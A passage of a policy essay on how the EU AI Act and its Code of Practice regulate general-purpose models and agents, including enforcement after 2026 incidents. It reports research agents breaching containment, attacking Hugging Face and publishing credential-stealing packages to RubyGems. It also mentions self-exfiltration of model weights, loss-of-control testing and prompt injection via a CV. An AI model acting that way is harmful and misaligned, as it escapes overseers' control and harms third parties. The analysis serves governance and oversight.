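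Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models that companies use only internally. The law firm Weil concludes that they generally do not, as long as the model is not essential for a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would cover internal models, and tests them against the Act's exceptions for scientific research and for development before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts whatever they keep in-house.

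Weil's two conditions could cover a lot. If a company's chatbot depends on an internal model that filters its answers, that model is probably essential to a service. OpenAI's research model is a harder case. It obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, which could affect people's rights, but OpenAI could reply that the condition covers how a company uses its model, not accidents.

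### Misuse and open weights

Someone who wants to commit fraud will not declare it as the intended purpose. A buyer could tell the software company that an office agent is for customer service, then use the agent to send thousands of scam emails. The agent's classification would not change, because "intended purpose" under the Act means the use the provider intends.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse, whereas the Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it. The model's developer is well placed to take some of these measures. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can look for the same scam across all its customers and close the accounts involved, while each software company sees only its own customers.

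A developer loses this ability when it publishes the model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Users can then run their own copies and train away the safeguards. The Commission's AI Office can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the provider cannot recall copies from private computers.

The EU's rules for models still apply when a developer publishes an open model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines count publishing a model in a public repository as one way of placing it on the market. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) mentions limited exemptions for open-source models, but these do not cover models with systemic risk. Since the developer cannot fix much after publication, it should first test the model with the safeguards removed. This is becoming more urgent, because OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including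 open-source ones, to match the abilities of its own soon.

Open models also help defenders. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that Hugging Face used one to work out what had happened during the attack. A ban on publishing weights would have taken that option away, whereas a rule based on what a model can do in tests would leave most open models unrestricted.

### Harm from many harmless deployments

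Suppose that ten employers use unrelated screening tools, and that each tool has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular qualified applicant. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is:

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001

If all ten tools instead use the same model and misread the same CVs in the same way, the chance that all ten reject her is 5%. Among 10,000 qualified applicants, about 500 would get no interview anywhere, compared with practically none in the first case.

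Real tools would fall somewhere between these extremes. But each employer would see the same 5% error rate in both cases, so a regulator that assessed the deployments one at a time could not tell the two cases apart. The model's developer, or an authority that compares results across employers, would have a better chance of doing so.

Agents can also make one another more dangerous. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the OpenAI incident involved roughly 1,200 agents, of which 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI found that the agents could do far more by pooling their work than any one of them could alone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders.

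### How a model gets the systemic-risk label

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of a model's declared use, and they are strictest for models with systemic risk. Most models enter this class because their training compute exceeds the Act's threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, its training data, how many businesses and people use it, and how it performs in tests. The list also includes the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission says these factors can be decisive.

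Autonomy matters because it affects how much a model can do before a person steps in, and tools matter because they let it change things. Two models might get the same score on a written computer security exam even though the first loses track of any task after ten minutes and the second can work for days with access to a computer. Only the second could plausibly carry out a long intrusion.

Tools and approval steps belong to the scaffold, not the model, so the Commission can assess only how well the model would work if someone gave it tools and time. The Commission can use that assessment to identify a risky model before anyone has built Deployment B, the recruitment agent, or the agent that cuts a retailer's cloud bill, but not to predict which permissions the employer or the retailer will grant.

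### What the Code of Practice requires

Providers of models with systemic risk have four extra duties, which WSGR Data Advisor (2026) summarises as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattacks. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to carry out these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

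Several parts of the Code concern agents. When signatories look for sources of risk, they have to consider whether the model can operate autonomously and plan over long periods, what tools it can access, how much human oversight it has and how it interacts with other AI systems. Their tests should use scaffolds and tools like those people are expected to use with the model. This matters because the same model can behave quite differently in different scaffolds, as Gringras found. Possible safeguards include ways to identify agents and monitor incidents among them.

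The risks that signatories must assess include loss of control, which the UN panel defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. To test for it, a developer could put a model in a simulated office with a mailbox and a browser, give it an impossible task, and see whether it gives up, asks for help or tries to get around its limits. The OpenAI incident suggests that impossible tasks are a particularly good test.

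The results would help everyone who later builds an agent on the model, including the software company behind Deployment B. But they would not show whether that agent ranks applicants fairly, which the company has to test itself.

The Code also covers how developers manage risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each signatory must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. At OpenAI, one team had seen the agents break their limits weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so a clear rule about whom to tell might have helped more than another test.

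### The EU's first enforcement test

The AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents. It can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

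The Commission started by talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. Foo's Reuters report of 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quoted officials as saying they were in contact with both companies. The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

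In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Commission then required the companies to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether this affected the EU, and explain what they had changed (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Commission does not appear to have announced any finding or fine by early December.

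Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, thinks the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

The opposing argument relies on the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Although the agents reached real companies, nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had planned such a trial. Gianmarco Gori, the legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not settled how the AI Office can use its powers on a model still being tested.

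The Commission has the better argument about models on their way to the market. The Act requires their providers to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and it would be strange if accidents during those tests fell outside the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol was such a model. Its agents took part in the OpenAI incident, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The argument doesn't work for the research model, which OpenAI never meant to sell.

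The available remedies also suit released products better, since taking a model off the market achieves little if it was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which measures they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

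### A definition of serious incident written for systems

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI points out that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models.

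The definition, read literally, may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure. The only plausible category is harm to property, but "property" in this context seems to mean physical objects.

The Commission's guidelines take a broader view and include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of a secure environment. The Institute for Law & AI argues from this example that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code also requires a report if a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to a serious breach. This broader reading is sensible because the AI Office cannot manage risks it does not know about. However, neither document binds the courts, and a company that prefers the narrow definition can argue that it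 does not have to report these breaches.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but not an earlier one. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Soares says the Act required OpenAI to report this incident too. The Institute for Law & AI is less certain, and suggests that OpenAI may not have done so partly because of doubts about what the duty covers.

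The Institute for Law & AI wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by a model count and to include near-misses that reveal a material increase in risk. It also suggests protecting companies that report from penalties, as aviation regulators do. This protection would probably produce more reports, but it should not extend to carelessness that the company failed to correct after an earlier report.

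California's SB 53 has a similar problem. Three of its four incident categories require physical harm to have occurred, and it covers only incidents involving a model above its compute threshold. The public does not know whether OpenAI's research model exceeded that threshold. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that large developers report incidents involving any of their models, including internal ones. This would tie the reporting duty to the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for frontier rules in general.

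### Burden, enforcement and voluntary codes

One objection to rules on models is that they burden harmless uses, since the model in Deployment A, the summariser, has to meet the same duties as the model in Deployment B. Google agreed to sign the Code but warned that EU regulation could stifle innovation, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025).

The direct cost is fairly limited. Secure Privacy estimates that the compute threshold covers roughly 5 to 15 providers worldwide. If one of them spent €10 million on evaluating a model that went into 10,000 products, the cost would be €1,000 per product, and the makers of those products would not have to repeat the work. The indirect effects are harder to dismiss. A safeguard against hacking may stop Deployment A from summarising an ordinary security report, and a delay for extra tests holds up every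 product waiting for the model.

Critics also doubt that the EU can enforce the rules. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led the Act's negotiation for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

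A small office can still do useful work if it asks good questions and can punish false or missing answers. The scientific panel helps with the questions, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for developers' staff to report violations. But 36 people cannot independently test every advanced model in several scaffolds, so the AI Office will depend heavily on the developers' own results.

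In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) considers this dependence a deeper problem than access. Developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. It would help the AI Office compare developers, although a developer could disclose a weak standard and keep using it.

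The Act itself imposes the duties behind the Code, so the Code being voluntary is less of a weakness than it seems. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, must still evaluate its models and reduce their risks, and must show the AI Office that its alternative way of doing so is adequate. The danger is that the AI Office will accept a signature as proof of compliance. Lawfare expects the office's first months of enforcement to determine whether developers treat the Code as a serious framework or a "voluntary gesture".

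### Dividing duties between the model and the deployment

A reasonable way to divide the duties is to give each one to the party that can most reliably prevent the harm. That party must be able to see the danger in time and change whatever causes it. If several parties can do both, it makes sense to choose the one that can fix the problem once for everybody.

| Harm | Who can prevent it most reliably | Main duty |
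|---|---|---|
| A model helps users attack computers or build weapons | The model's developer, which can test and train it before release | Model |
| A model escapes during a test | The developer and any company that supplies the test environment | Model, including before release |
| Someone steals the parameters | The developer | Model |
| Criminals misuse a model that the developer hosts | The developer, which can compare activity across customers | Model, with criminal law for the user |
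| Criminals misuse a downloaded model | The developer, but only before publication | Model before publication; criminal law afterwards |
| A recruitment agent rejects qualified applicants | The agent's provider through tests; the employer through review | Deployment |
| A cloud agent deletes backups | The agent's provider and the retailer, which control its permissions | Deployment |
| A hidden instruction in a CV misleads an agent | The developer can make the model harder to fool; the agent's provider can limit what it can do | Both |
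| Many employers' tools reject the same people | The developer or an authority, by comparing deployments | Model, with data from deployers |

Under this division, the summariser's provider takes on very few extra duties for Deployment A, however capable the model is. The retailer would have to limit the cloud agent's permissions, even though no list includes the agent's use, because the model's developer cannot see which backups the agent can delete.

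Some duties should overlap. A developer can reduce the chance that a model follows a hidden instruction but cannot eliminate it, so the agent's provider also needs to restrict access to other applicants' files. Anthropic took a similar approach after its incidents, planning its fixes as though it alone were responsible even though Irregular shared the fault. If each company had relied on the other to check the internet connection, the same mistake could have happened again.

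The test also shows where a duty needs outside supervision. OpenAI was in the best position to stop its agents, but almost eight weeks passed between their first unauthorised internet access and the security alert that led to its investigation. A company that can prevent a harm may still fail to do so, and the developer's duties therefore need to include reporting and access for the AI Office.

Different authorities supervise the two sets of duties. The AI Office enforces the rules for models and for systems whose provider also developed the model, while national authorities supervise most other systems. If OpenAI sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would therefore oversee both the agent and its model. For Deployment B, it would oversee only the model. National supervision is behind schedule. EU countries had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would act as their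 single point of contact, but 高 reports that only eight had done so by March 2026. The software company can report a model provider's suspected violations directly to the AI Office, through a channel for such reports.
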